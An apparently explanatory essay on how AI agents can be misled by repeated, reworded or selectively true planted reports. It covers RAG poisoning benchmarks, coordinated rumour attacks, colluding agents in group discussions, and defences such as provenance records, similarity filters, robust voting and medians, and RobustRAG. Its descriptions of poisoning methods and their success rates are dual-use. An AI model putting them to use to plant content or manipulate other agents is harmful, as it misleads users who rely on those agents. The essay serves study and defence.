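In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured how much repeated reports sway language models. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and attributed the reports to invented news outlets, so the models had no other information to judge the claims by. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

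| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

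Whether Llama accepted a claim depended entirely on the outlet names, even though anyone can invent an outlet for free. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, one account posting a table twice had almost the same effect as two accounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording and accepted every claim once the three reports were worded differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted claims with little need for a second report. All four models are well behind the current frontier.

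More copies didn't always help. Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten identical reports (44% and 50%) than with three.

Copying is also normal in honest journalism. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. They then labelled 150 of the matches. Most were news-agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces, and 27 were false matches. An agent therefore can't treat every copy as a sign of manipulation.

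### Six planted passages in different words

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested what an attacker gains by varying the wording of planted passages. For each question, they planted six "polymorphic" passages that made the same claim in different words, all supporting one wrong answer. For comparison, they made sets of six nearly identical passages.

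The researchers filled the ten slots themselves to separate the effect of wording from that of search ranking. Each question came with the six planted passages, plus two that supported the correct answer and two neutral ones. The model, Qwen2.5 72B, answered 500 questions this way.

| Planted passages | Correct answer | Target answer | No answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
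| Varied wording | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

Varied wording made the target answer almost six times as common, but the copies lowered accuracy at least as much. With nothing planted, the same model answered 44% to 47% of the full set of 2,982 questions correctly. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from giving the right answer may not need to vary the wording.

The 4.0% is surprisingly low, given how well repetition worked in the other two studies. Passage quality could be part of the reason. When Lee and Kim checked 100 of the varied sets by hand, only 76 fully supported the target answer. In a varied set, five other passages can make up for a weak one, which isn't possible when all six are copies of it. The comparison also used only one model and one mix of passages, so the size of the gap may differ in other systems.

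Varied wording also gets past simple filters. A word-overlap filter, which measures the fraction of all the words in two passages that appear in both, caught every set of copies but none of the varied sets. Filters that compare meaning by the cosine between embedding vectors did better.

| Filter | Copies caught | Varied sets caught | Honest pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
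| Cosine of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Cosine of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Cosine of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle cosine setting catches most varied sets and flags only 1.8% of honest pairs. But ten pages on one topic form 45 pairs, so an agent reading ten honest pages would wrongly match about 0.8 pairs per question on average.

In Lee and Kim's more realistic test, the planted passages had to compete for slots, and about four of the six usually got in. The attack raised the share of target answers by 13.5 to 20.9 percentage points, while correct answers and refusals became less common. Lee and Kim emphasise that between 47% and 66% of replies under attack were either refusals or wrong answers other than the target, which the attack success rate doesn't count. That share was higher without the attack, at 52% to 71%, in all ten combinations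 of five models and two search systems. Hard questions and strict scoring probably explain most of these failures.

Comparing replies to the same question better supports their point. Of the questions that Qwen2.5 72B answered correctly with nothing planted, it still answered 30% correctly when six of the ten slots held varied planted passages. It gave the target answer to 26% of them, no answer to 31% and another wrong answer to 12%. The attack success rate would therefore miss more than half of the correct answers the model lost.

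### Why the reports alone can't settle the matter

A better filter would help, but no filter that reads only the reports can be right every time. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this with two reports.

Suppose maker B's camera is equally likely to overheat or not, and any review is right about this 70% of the time. The agent finds two reviews, and both report overheating. If the reviewers tested the camera independently, they are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The chance that the camera overheats is then

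0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5%.

If the second reviewer copied the first, the chance is still 70%. The agent sees the same two texts whether or not the second reviewer copied the first, so any fixed rule gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in at least one. The best compromise, 77.2%, is off by 7.2 percentage points in both cases. Choosing between the answers at random doesn't remove the problem.

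Bara uses this idea to define a report that adds nothing. Write Θ for the unknown fact, *R* for the reports the agent has already admitted and *Z* for a new one. The new report adds nothing if

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0.

The left side, called conditional mutual information, measures how much *Z* reduces uncertainty about Θ, on average, for someone who already knows *R*. It does not depend on who wrote the report, how it is worded or whether the writer meant to deceive. An honest summary of a review adds no information if it repeats only what the agent already knows from the review.

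What matters is the evidence root, the original observation or document from which one or more reports descend. However many reports descend from one root, together they can't contain more information about the fact than the root does. (A language model that writes a summary may add knowledge from its training, which then counts as a further root.)

### What several reports from one root are worth

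Several reports based on the same source can still be worth more than one report. If three people read the same long laboratory test, each may misread something different, and comparing their accounts removes some of the mistakes. Errors in the test itself remain in all three accounts.

Suppose each report is a number whose error has variance *v*, and the errors of any two reports have correlation ρ. The average of *m* such reports has an error variance of

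*v* [1 + ρ(*m* − 1)] / *m*.

The average of *n* independent reports has an error variance of *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal shows that the *m* reports are worth

*n* = *m* / [1 + ρ(*m* − 1)]

independent ones. Each report should therefore count for only 1/[1 + ρ(*m* − 1)] of its usual weight. Six reports with a correlation of 0.7 count as 6/4.5, or about 1.3. Thirty-two count as 1.41, and no number of them can count as more than 1/0.7, or 1.43.

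Statisticians have long used this formula for surveys. It is exact when errors are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation, conditions that real web pages won't meet precisely. An agent also rarely knows ρ, which is the harder problem.

Bara tested the theory by having a small Claude model read memos about fictional companies and work out each company's total revenue from the figures given. The memos themselves could be somewhat wrong about the true revenue. A simple method combined the model's reports as if they were independent and calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one report, the range contained it 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, this fell to 26.3%, because each extra report narrowed the range but hardly made the estimate more accurate.

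When 16 reports came from 16 separate memos, the simple method did as well as one that was given the source memo of each report (0.927 for both). When all 16 came from one memo, the proportion fell to 0.400 for the simple method and 0.860 for the other.

Knowing the memo didn't fully solve the problem, because the model tended to repeat its own mistakes when it reread a memo. These reading errors had a correlation of 0.719, but the ρ in the formula also includes the memo's own error. Combining both kinds of error using Bara's estimates gives a ρ of about 0.81, so the 32 reports were equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones. The simple method's ranges should have been about five times too narrow, close to the factor of 5.5 Bara observed. Once the calculation allowed for repeated mistakes, the proportion stayed between 0.940 and 0.953.

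The opinions of several copies of one AI model reading the same page should therefore count for little more than the opinion of one copy.

### Falsehoods made of true statements

An attacker can also suggest a false story by posting true statements from several accounts. Suppose one account reports that maker B changed its battery supplier in March, another reports that a different product from that supplier caught fire, and a third posts a photograph of a broken B camera. Even if all three posts are true, a reader could wrongly conclude that B's batteries are dangerous, and B would have no false statement to refute.

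Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lying with Truths*, using tweets about six news events, including the 2014 Sydney siege and the Germanwings crash. AI agents working for the attacker selected and edited true tweets to suggest a rumour, and several accounts posted the results. A separate model then read the posts as a neutral analyst, and the attack succeeded if that model accepted the rumour.

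| Model reading the posts | Accepted the rumour |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 76.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.4% |
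| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 42.4% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable, but the evidence is mixed. Asking two small models to reason step by step raised the attack's success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the distilled DeepSeek models, which are trained to reason, were mostly more vulnerable than the ordinary Qwen models. However, among the commercial models, the attack succeeded less often against the larger GPT-4.1 models than the smaller ones, and least often against the newest Claude model. None of the 14 models tested is close to the current frontier.

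The main results also omit the rates at which the same models accept these rumours after reading an ordinary selection of true tweets, so readers cannot tell how much of the 42% to 92% the attack caused. Some of the target rumours were unverified rather than known to be false. An AI agent checked whether the edited posts were still true, so a few may have been untrue.

Tests with parts of the method removed show that the attack had some effect. On the Charlie Hebdo shooting, the full method succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% without the step that ordered the posts and 26.8% when a single agent did all the work. Choosing and editing the posts therefore seems to matter more than ordering them.

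Asking more analysts didn't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues combined the analysts' conclusions by majority vote or gave them to another AI judge, and both methods accepted the rumour well over half the time. The analysts had all read the same posts, so their votes had, in Bara's terms, few separate roots.

### Rivals with a common enemy

Makers A and B can both gain from a false claim about maker C, even without communicating. They can gain in the same way from discrediting an honest laboratory that found faults in their cameras.

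Suppose the agent has a 90% probability of trusting the laboratory. If it trusts the laboratory, it buys maker C's camera. Otherwise it buys A's or B's with equal probability. A page attacking the laboratory's reputation lowers the probability of trust by 30 percentage points, and a second page by another rival lowers it by 30 more. If a sale is worth 10, each attack is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 to A and the same to B, whichever of them makes it.

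If an attack costs 1, each maker gains by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and trust in the laboratory falls to 30%. If an attack costs 2, neither will attack alone, because it would gain only 1.5. If both attacked, each would gain 3, but each would have to rely on the other to attack too. Tacit coordination therefore produces only attacks that are worthwhile for each party alone, while an explicit agreement makes more expensive attacks possible.

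Experiments seem to have covered only explicit coordination. In *GroupGuard*, Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) placed two attackers in groups of five AI agents that discussed a question for up to three rounds. In one strategy, targeted suppression, the attackers kept casting doubt on a single honest participant. The group then gave a wrong answer in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the model. Two older attacks without coordination led to wrong answers in 27% to 47% of cases. With one of the three models, Qwen3-235B, the more effective of the older attacks did about as well as targeted suppression (47.4% against 47.8%).

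The attackers could coordinate only by reading the public discussion, much as makers A and B can read each other's pages. But the researchers had given them a common strategy, so the experiment doesn't show whether independent rivals would find one.

Tacit coordination is also harder to detect. A search for shared owners, copied text or secret messages would find nothing. Tao and colleagues look for doubts about one participant that come from only a few others, but several honest reviewers who notice the same invented laboratory result would also produce this pattern. An agent would do better to ask who gains from a criticism, and to treat A's and B's attacks on the laboratory as serving the same interest.

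### Records of where a claim came from

If the agent can't tell from the texts what sources they draw on, it needs other information, such as provenance records, which list the sources used in each report. With these, the agent could see that five reviews are all based on one press release.

*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system modelled on how Islamic scholars judge a saying by the chain of people who passed it on. The system gives a claim extra credit only if separate chains support it, and refuses that credit when the chains share an earlier source or passed through the same family of AI models. It correctly refused in eight test cases designed to catch such errors. The tests show that the rules work as intended when the records are right, but not that apparently separate chains are independent.

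Bara explains why no record can establish that two reports are independent. Two laboratories with no source in common may still have tested cameras from the same faulty batch. A record can also be genuine while the original observation is false, and an attacker can invent both the observation and its record. If reports from separate sources get more weight, every seller has a reason to hide shared sources.

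A statement in the text about its own origin is weaker still. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), such statements change how much weight models give a report even when nothing authenticates them, so whoever writes the text can influence its weight by claiming a better origin. Somewhat more reassuringly, Metales and colleagues found that a false note saying three copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any of the four models.

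Notes that lower trust have a different drawback, since they can lower it for true claims too. When a note labelled several reports as coming from one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected true claims as well as false ones, even though it accepted 64% of false claims from a single report with no note. An attacker might therefore discredit honest news by labelling it as copied.

### Making identities expensive

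Douceur considers tests that require each identity to use computing power, storage or communication capacity. These tests limit a party to as many identities as its resources can support. If maker A has 50 times the resources of the poorest honest reviewer, any test that the reviewer can pass lets A pass as 50 identities. A $100 deposit for each review site would cost A only $500 for five sites, but could drive out a hobbyist.

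The tests must also take place at the same time. Otherwise, one party can pass with one identity, free up its resources and pass again with the next. A deposit that stays locked for as long as the site exists prevents this, but a one-time puzzle doesn't. Neither would stop a cheat from abandoning a name with a bad reputation and qualifying for a new one, as sellers do when they re-enter a marketplace.

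Letting established sites vouch for new ones is no safer. If a new site needs three sponsors, a company that controls three accepted sites can sponsor as many more as it likes.

That leaves a trusted authority that issues one certificate to each party. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls certification the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. One party can get several by registering subsidiaries or borrowing other people's names. For AI agents, even standards for identity are missing, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026).

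Even a perfect certificate would prove only that two parties are distinct, and distinct parties can still share a goal. Maker A and a dealer who earns commission on its cameras would each qualify for a certificate, as would rivals A and B when they attack the same laboratory.

### Grouping reports by origin

An agent without reliable records can estimate which reports share an origin and show the model only one report per origin. Metales and colleagues tried this with false claims inserted among 15,084 real news articles. Their text-matching detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original but none of the rewrites by three AI models. They added a test that compares the names, dates and numbers in two reports, because a rewrite usually keeps these details while independent reporting adds new ones.

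This second test caught 81% to 91% of plain AI rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. With both detectors in use, the share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. The second test is much weaker on ordinary journalism. It caught only 17% of articles that reporters had based on the same source, because reporters add their own details.

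Grouping reports by similarity can fail badly if an attacker controls their style. In another of Bara's experiments, four reports came either from one memo or from four. Changing only the style of their explanations changed the number of groups that a similarity filter found by 1.4 on average. Changing the number of memos from one to four changed it by only 0.04. Bara designed this as an artificial stress test, so ordinary reports may be easier to sort.

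Grouping reports correctly by source does not settle how much weight each group should get. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave recent models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt disclosed how closely the reports from one source depended on each other, so the exact probability was known. The researchers then told the models to count each source only once.

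Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule of counting reports from the same source once almost exactly in all 744 cases where those reports made independent mistakes. Their answers got worse as a result, because both had given nearly perfect probabilities without the instruction. For example, three independent reports that agree raise a 50% probability to 86.5%, but counting them once raises it only to 65%. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, did worse with the rule when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. The rule gives the correct probability only when the reports are pure copies, and an agent on the web doesn't know how close its sources are to that.

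Grouping fails to link sources that agree on a lie but write their own reports. Metales and colleagues simulated a learner that accepted any claim supported by two apparently separate groups. It accepted every lie told by two colluding sources, and it rejected half of the true claims because only one source had reported them.

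## How many dishonest sources a combining rule can tolerate

An agent that knew which of its sources were independent would still need a rule for combining their reports, and any rule fails if enough sources lie. The number of liars needed depends on the rule and on whether they agree with each other. Computer scientists worked out the limits for networks of machines long before language models existed.

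### Machines that must agree and a reader that must choose

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, asked how a computer system can stay reliable when some of its parts have Byzantine faults, meaning that they may do anything, including giving different values to different machines. The paper describes the machines as generals camped around an enemy city. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

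With three generals, one traitor is enough to prevent the loyal ones from agreeing. Suppose the commander orders lieutenant 1 to attack, but lieutenant 2 reports that the commander ordered him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

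A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what he heard, then follows the majority of the three values he has. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each still have two true values, so they follow the correct order. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants all have the same three values and make the same choice. Tolerating *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so more than two-thirds must be loyal. This limit disappears if the generals can sign their messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, because the lieutenants can then identify a commander who signs conflicting orders as a traitor.

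An agent choosing a camera has an easier task because it is the only reader, so sources can't cause disagreement by giving different readers different reports. It needs only a rule under which a few liars can't cause a bad decision. For a choice between two options, Lamport and colleagues suggest a majority vote. If the honest sources agree, they need to make up more than half of the total instead of more than two-thirds. They must again exceed two-thirds if several agents have to reach the same decision by exchanging unsigned messages. Signatures are less useful to a single reader because they prove who sent a report but not that it is true.

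### A vote among ten sources

The results in this part are derived, not found by experiment. They assume that each source backs exactly one answer and counts once, that the answer with the most support wins, and that no source can affect how the agent counts the others. A successful prompt injection would break the last assumption.

Suppose four honest sources recommend maker D's camera and six dishonest ones recommend something else. If the six are united, they win by six votes to four. If they are three rival pairs with different targets, D's camera wins with four votes to two, two and two, even though 60% of the sources are dishonest. Write *a* for the number of honest sources that back the right answer and *c* for the size of the largest coalition. If no honest source backs a wrong answer, the vote is right whenever

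*a* > *c*.

The number of dishonest sources a combining rule can tolerate depends on how they are divided among rivals. If *n* rivals each control the same number of dishonest sources and the honest sources all agree, the honest sources must make up more than 1/(*n* + 1) of the total.

| Situation | Share of sources that must be honest |
|---|---|
| Machines exchanging unsigned messages | More than 2/3 |
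| One reader, attackers united | More than 1/2 |
| One reader, two equal rivals | More than 1/3 |
| One reader, three equal rivals | More than 1/4 |

Rivals can split the vote only if the question has more than one wrong answer. A yes-or-no question, such as whether B's camera overheats, has only one, so rivals who want the wrong answer all vote for it and the limit is always one-half.

Disagreement among the honest sources is a more common problem. If two of the four recommend D's camera and two recommend E's, both cameras tie with the three planted answers at two votes each. An honest source that mistakenly backs an attacker's target takes a vote from the right answer and gives one to the attacker, so a single mistake turns a four-to-two lead into a three-to-three tie.

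*Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus*, a 2003 paper on agreement among machines, defines a weaker goal for sources that disagree. The chosen answer may have at most δ fewer honest supporters than any other answer. A simple vote achieves this with δ = *c*. The winner has at least as many votes as any other answer, so it can trail in honest support by at most the number of votes that attackers gave it.

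The agent needs a separate rule for breaking ties, and attackers can exploit it. For example, if the agent breaks ties by search ranking, the maker with the best-ranked pages wins every tie.

An agent can avoid close calls by answering only when more than half of its sources agree, but it then loses the benefit of the attackers' rivalry. With ten sources, the honest ones need six votes, as many as they would need against united attackers. D's camera gets only four, so the agent recommends nothing, even though none of the three pairs could have blocked the answer alone and perhaps none wanted to.

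Coalitions can also change. The pair working for maker A cannot win with two votes. If A and B agree to back the same camera, their pairs tie with the honest sources, and if the third pair joins them, they win. The three makers would have to prefer that outcome to a sale for D, or pay one another to accept it.

Even when honest sources disagree, any answer with more than *c* votes has at least one honest supporter, because no coalition is large enough to have cast all those votes. Fitzi and Garay (2002), in *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus*, similarly require machines to settle on a value that at least one honest machine held at the start.

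### Averages and medians

Many questions have numerical answers, such as how many photos A's camera takes per charge. For these questions, lies in opposite directions can cancel out instead of just splitting the vote.

Suppose *h* sources report honest figures, *u* attackers report figures above all of these and *d* attackers report figures below them. In a list sorted from low to high, the *d* low figures come first, then the honest ones. The median is in position (*h* + *u* + *d* + 1)/2 of the whole list. Subtracting *d* gives its position among the honest figures:

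(*h* + 1)/2 + (*u* − *d*)/2.

The first term is the position of the honest median, so the attackers move the result by (*u* − *d*)/2 places, where half a place means halfway between two neighbouring figures. The result stays within the range of honest figures as long as *u* and *d* differ by less than *h*. This derivation also assumes that each source counts once. Choosing a less extreme figure can't move the median any further.

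Three honest sources can therefore withstand eight attackers if four push the result up and four push it down, but not if all eight push it the same way. The table compares the median with two kinds of average, using honest figures of 380, 400 and 420 photos. The trimmed mean drops the four highest and four lowest figures, then averages the remaining three.

| Attackers' figures | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
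|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 900, four at 50 | 455 | 400 | 400 |
| Three at 900, one at 10,000, four at 50 | 1,282 | 400 | 400 |
| Five at 900, three at 50 | 532 | 420 | 573 |
| Eight at 900 | 764 | 900 | 900 |

An ordinary mean is a poor defence because opposing lies cancel only if they are equally large. One attacker can move the mean as far as it likes by reporting a more extreme figure, which gives rivals a reason to exaggerate more and more. The median still depends on how many attackers there are, but once their lies are outside the honest range, making them larger has no further effect.

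A trimmed mean stays within the honest range if the attackers pushing it up, and those pushing it down, each number no more than the figures dropped from each end. In the third row, five attackers push up but the rule drops only four high figures, so one figure of 900 stays in the average. Dropping five from each end would leave only the median, which therefore tolerates the most attackers. A lighter trim uses more of the honest figures and can average out their ordinary errors.

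Neither the vote nor the median is always the safer choice. In the first row, if all three honest sources had said exactly 400, they would have come last in a vote, with three votes against four for each of the other two answers. Now suppose four honest sources say a good camera costs $400, while three pairs of dealers say $500, $600 and $700. The honest sources win the vote, but the median is $500 because all the dealers' prices are too high. Sources have to give the same answer to act as a coalition against a vote, but against a median they effectively form one whenever they err on the same side.

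### Listing who might cheat together

An agent may know something about which of its sources could be dishonest at the same time, but a simple count of dishonest sources ignores this. Hirt and Maurer (1997), in *Complete Characterization of Adversaries Tolerable in Secure Multi-Party Computation*, replaced the count with an adversary structure, a list in which each entry is a set of parties that might all be corrupt at once. They studied multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their private inputs to one another.

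*General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-Party Computation* (Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, 1999) summarises the results. If corrupt parties pool what they see but otherwise follow the rules, the others can compute any function securely if and only if no two of the possible corrupt sets together include every party. If corrupt parties may also lie, the condition is that no three of these sets together include every party. The two-set condition is enough again if the parties have a channel that delivers the same message to all of them and can accept a tiny chance of error.

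The familiar limits on the number of corrupt parties are special cases in which any *t* of *n* parties may be corrupt, so the list contains every set of *t* parties. Two such sets can't cover everyone if *t* is less than *n*/2, and three can't if *t* is less than *n*/3.

Listing which machines can be corrupt together can show that a system is safe when the maximum number of corrupt machines suggests it isn't. Suppose four owners share ten machines. One owner has four machines, the others have two each, and at most one owner is dishonest. Up to four machines may therefore be corrupt, and three arbitrary sets of four could cover all ten. But any three owners have at most 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 machines between them, so the three-set condition holds.

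The two-set condition is the relevant one for a single reader whose honest sources all report the truth. This is also a derivation. An answer can be true only if all the sources that contradict it belong to one set on the list. Every source contradicts at least one of any two different answers, so both answers can remain possible only if two sets on the list together include every source.

Suppose one publisher owns six of the agent's ten pages, and four other owners have one page each. The agent knows that at most one of these five owners is dishonest. If the publisher's six pages recommend A's camera and the other four recommend D's, the agent should believe the four, even though a majority vote of the pages would choose A's. A single dishonest owner could have made all six pages wrong, but the four could be wrong only if all four of their owners had lied.

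This theory only partly covers the case of several separate attackers. In the model, a single adversary corrupts one set from the list, and nobody knows in advance which one. If makers A and B and the fake shop all lie about the same question, the list must include their five pages as one set, and the theory then allows for all five telling the same lie. It can represent who might be dishonest at the same time, but not that the attackers want different answers.

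To benefit from rivalry, the agent would also need to know which sources might push for the same answer. In the original camera search, five pages in total may be dishonest, but no more than two of them promote the same camera. If three pages recommend a camera, at least one of them is therefore honest. A and B are allies when a claim is against maker C, so the agent would need five pages to agree on such a claim before it could be sure that at least one was honest.

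Hirt and Tschudi, in *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation*, argue that such lists describe real situations better than counts do, particularly for small groups, but warn that their length can grow exponentially with the number of parties. Ten sources already have 1,024 possible subsets. An agent on the open web would struggle to write such a list at all, because it rarely knows who owns which page.

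### Honest experts who make mistakes

The derivations above mostly assume that honest sources are right. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) studies the best rule when they are sometimes wrong. In its main model, *n* experts answer a yes-or-no question. The honest ones are all equally reliable, but their mistakes may be related in any way, as when many reviewers rely on the same press release. The other *k* experts know the truth, see everyone's reports and collude.

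The reader states a probability that the answer is yes. Guo and Kong compare this reader with an ideal one who sees only the honest reports and knows how the experts' mistakes are related. The reader's regret is their expected error minus the ideal reader's, and the best rule has the smallest worst-case regret.

If error means the absolute difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no), the best rule is a trimmed mean. It drops *k* reports from each end and averages the rest. With *x* yes reports, the probability is

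(*x* − *k*)/(*n* − 2*k*),

or 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range. With ten experts, two of them adversaries, and seven yes reports, the rule gives 5/6, or 83%. With eight or more, it gives 100%.

This holds only if the share of adversaries is small enough. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand and each honest expert is right with probability *q*. The condition in the theorem then simplifies to

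(1 − *k*/*n*) *q* ≥ 1/2.

On average, at least half of all reports must be both honest and correct. If honest experts are right 80% of the time, a group of ten can include three adversaries but not four. Beyond that point, the reader can do no better than to ignore the reports and always give the same answer.

With experts who are right 80% of the time, the worst-case regret is 0.20 with no adversaries, 0.27 when adversaries make up 20% of the group, and 0.35 when they make up 30%. Ignoring everyone gives a regret of 0.50. These figures are the same for ten experts as for a thousand, because in the worst case the honest experts' mistakes are so closely related that consulting more of them doesn't help.

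The reader also has to guess how many adversaries there are. Guo and Kong find that regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in this guess, but their exact formula seems to be wrong. With ten experts and two adversaries, it gives a negative regret for a reader who drops no reports, which is impossible in this model. Recalculating from their definitions gives these results for the same group:

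| Reports dropped from each end | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 (the true number) | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.32 |

Too much caution can therefore be nearly as costly as too little.

If error means the squared difference, which weights large errors more heavily, the best rule gives probabilities closer to 50%. In the same example, its answer stays between 27% and 73%, however many experts agree. To use the rule, the reader must also know how reliable the honest experts are. A reader who knows neither this nor how likely a yes was beforehand can do no better than answer 50% every time.

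Guo and Kong tested their squared-error rule on 100 image classifiers that decided whether a picture belonged to a class such as cats. When they added adversaries that always opposed the honest majority, their rule did best and a majority vote came close, while simple averaging got much worse as the number of adversaries grew. When there were only a few adversaries and they answered at random, simple averaging did better than the squared-error rule, which Guo and Kong describe as "overly conservative" in that case. Adversaries with rival targets differ from those that answer at random, but neither kind coordinates, so a defence against collusion guards against something that neither does.

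For questions with more than two possible answers, the best rule drops up to *k* reports for each answer and then follows one of the remaining reports at random. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the share of adversaries be less than one divided by the number of possible answers, which is less than 20% when choosing among five cameras. When attackers are rivals, however, more possible answers can help the reader because the attackers can split among more of them.

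### When one liar is enough

The results are much worse if experts report probabilities and some honest experts know far more than others. Suppose one laboratory knows for certain whether B's camera overheats, while the honest reviewers don't know and say 50%. A single adversary can report the opposite of what the laboratory reports, so the reader sees one 0% and one 100% whichever is true. Adding more uninformed reviewers doesn't help. Guo and Kong prove that the best rule in this situation is to ignore all the reports.

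With *m* possible answers and one informed honest source, *m* − 1 adversaries are enough to defeat a combining rule if each claims to be certain of a different wrong answer. Rivals would do this without coordinating. Suppose D's camera is the best of three and only one laboratory has tested them. Makers A and B need only each publish a confident test result favoring their own camera, and the agent then sees three laboratories that each name a different winner. This fits the rule for votes, since each adversary is a coalition of one, which a single informed honest source doesn't outnumber.

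More generally, Guo and Kong bound the regret by how far *k* experts could shift the ideal reader's answer. If every possible combination of honest reports has a reasonable chance of occurring, the regret under squared error is roughly proportional to the square of that shift. A few attackers can therefore do the most damage when the evidence depends on a few sources, as it often does for a new or obscure product.

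### Why designers assume full collusion

Designers usually plan for a single adversary that controls every dishonest party. *Payment Does Not Imply Consensus (For Distributed Payment Systems)* (2021) presents this as a useful way to think about the problem. In *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (2021), the adversary coordinates its machines perfectly, so each can act on messages that any other has received.

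As in the camera search, a guarantee against attackers who work together also covers rivals, no matter which of them owns which pages. It still holds if the rivals later make a deal, whereas an agent that relied on their rivalry would lose its protection once two makers found it worthwhile to cooperate.

An agent this cautious often can't answer. If six united pages may be dishonest, the agent needs seven votes for an answer to be sure that at least one comes from an honest source. The example has only four honest sources, so an agent with this rule would refuse to recommend D's camera even though it leads by four votes to two. The agent could read more pages, but it would need at least three more honest ones, and each additional page could contain an injected command.

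Fitzi, Hirt and colleagues point out in *Two-Threshold Broadcast and Detectable Multi-Party Computation* that standard protocols become completely insecure once the number of dishonest parties exceeds the limit. They propose protocols with full security up to a low limit and weaker security up to a higher one. According to *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023), researchers have increased fault tolerance in closed networks, such as data centres, by distinguishing between kinds of fault, but have explored this approach less for open networks, which resemble the web more closely.

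An agent that counts its sources could state the assumption behind its recommendation. If the votes are four, two, two and two, it could say that D's camera has at least one honest recommendation unless four or more of the ten pages are working together. Most users would probably accept that risk for a $50 camera, but for a $5,000 one they might want the agent to find out who owns the four pages that recommend it.

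## Defences that question each source separately

A vote among sources is safe only if no source can change how the agent reads the others. When the model reads all ten pages as one text, a page can do this. One remedy is to ask the user's question ten times, with a single page each time, and then combine the ten answers. Maker A's page can then corrupt only the answer based on it.

The difficult part is combining the answers. "D's camera" and "I'd choose D, mainly for the battery" are both votes for D, but a program that compares text won't match them. If a language model does the matching, a planted answer may mislead it.

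### Counting keywords

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defence of this kind with a proven guarantee. In its keyword version, the model answers the question separately from each page, or replies "I don't know" if the page doesn't help. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one, so repeating a word within one answer doesn't raise its count. The program then drops keywords whose count is below a threshold, sorts the rest alphabetically and gives them to the model, which answers from this list without seeing the pages again.

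For short questions, the threshold is three or 20% of the usable answers, whichever is lower, so with ten usable answers it is two. Suppose four of the honest pages in the camera search recommend D's camera and the fifth recommends E's.

| Keyword | Answers containing it | Kept at a threshold of 2 | Kept at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's camera | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| A's camera | 2 | Yes | No |
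| B's camera | 2 | Yes | No |
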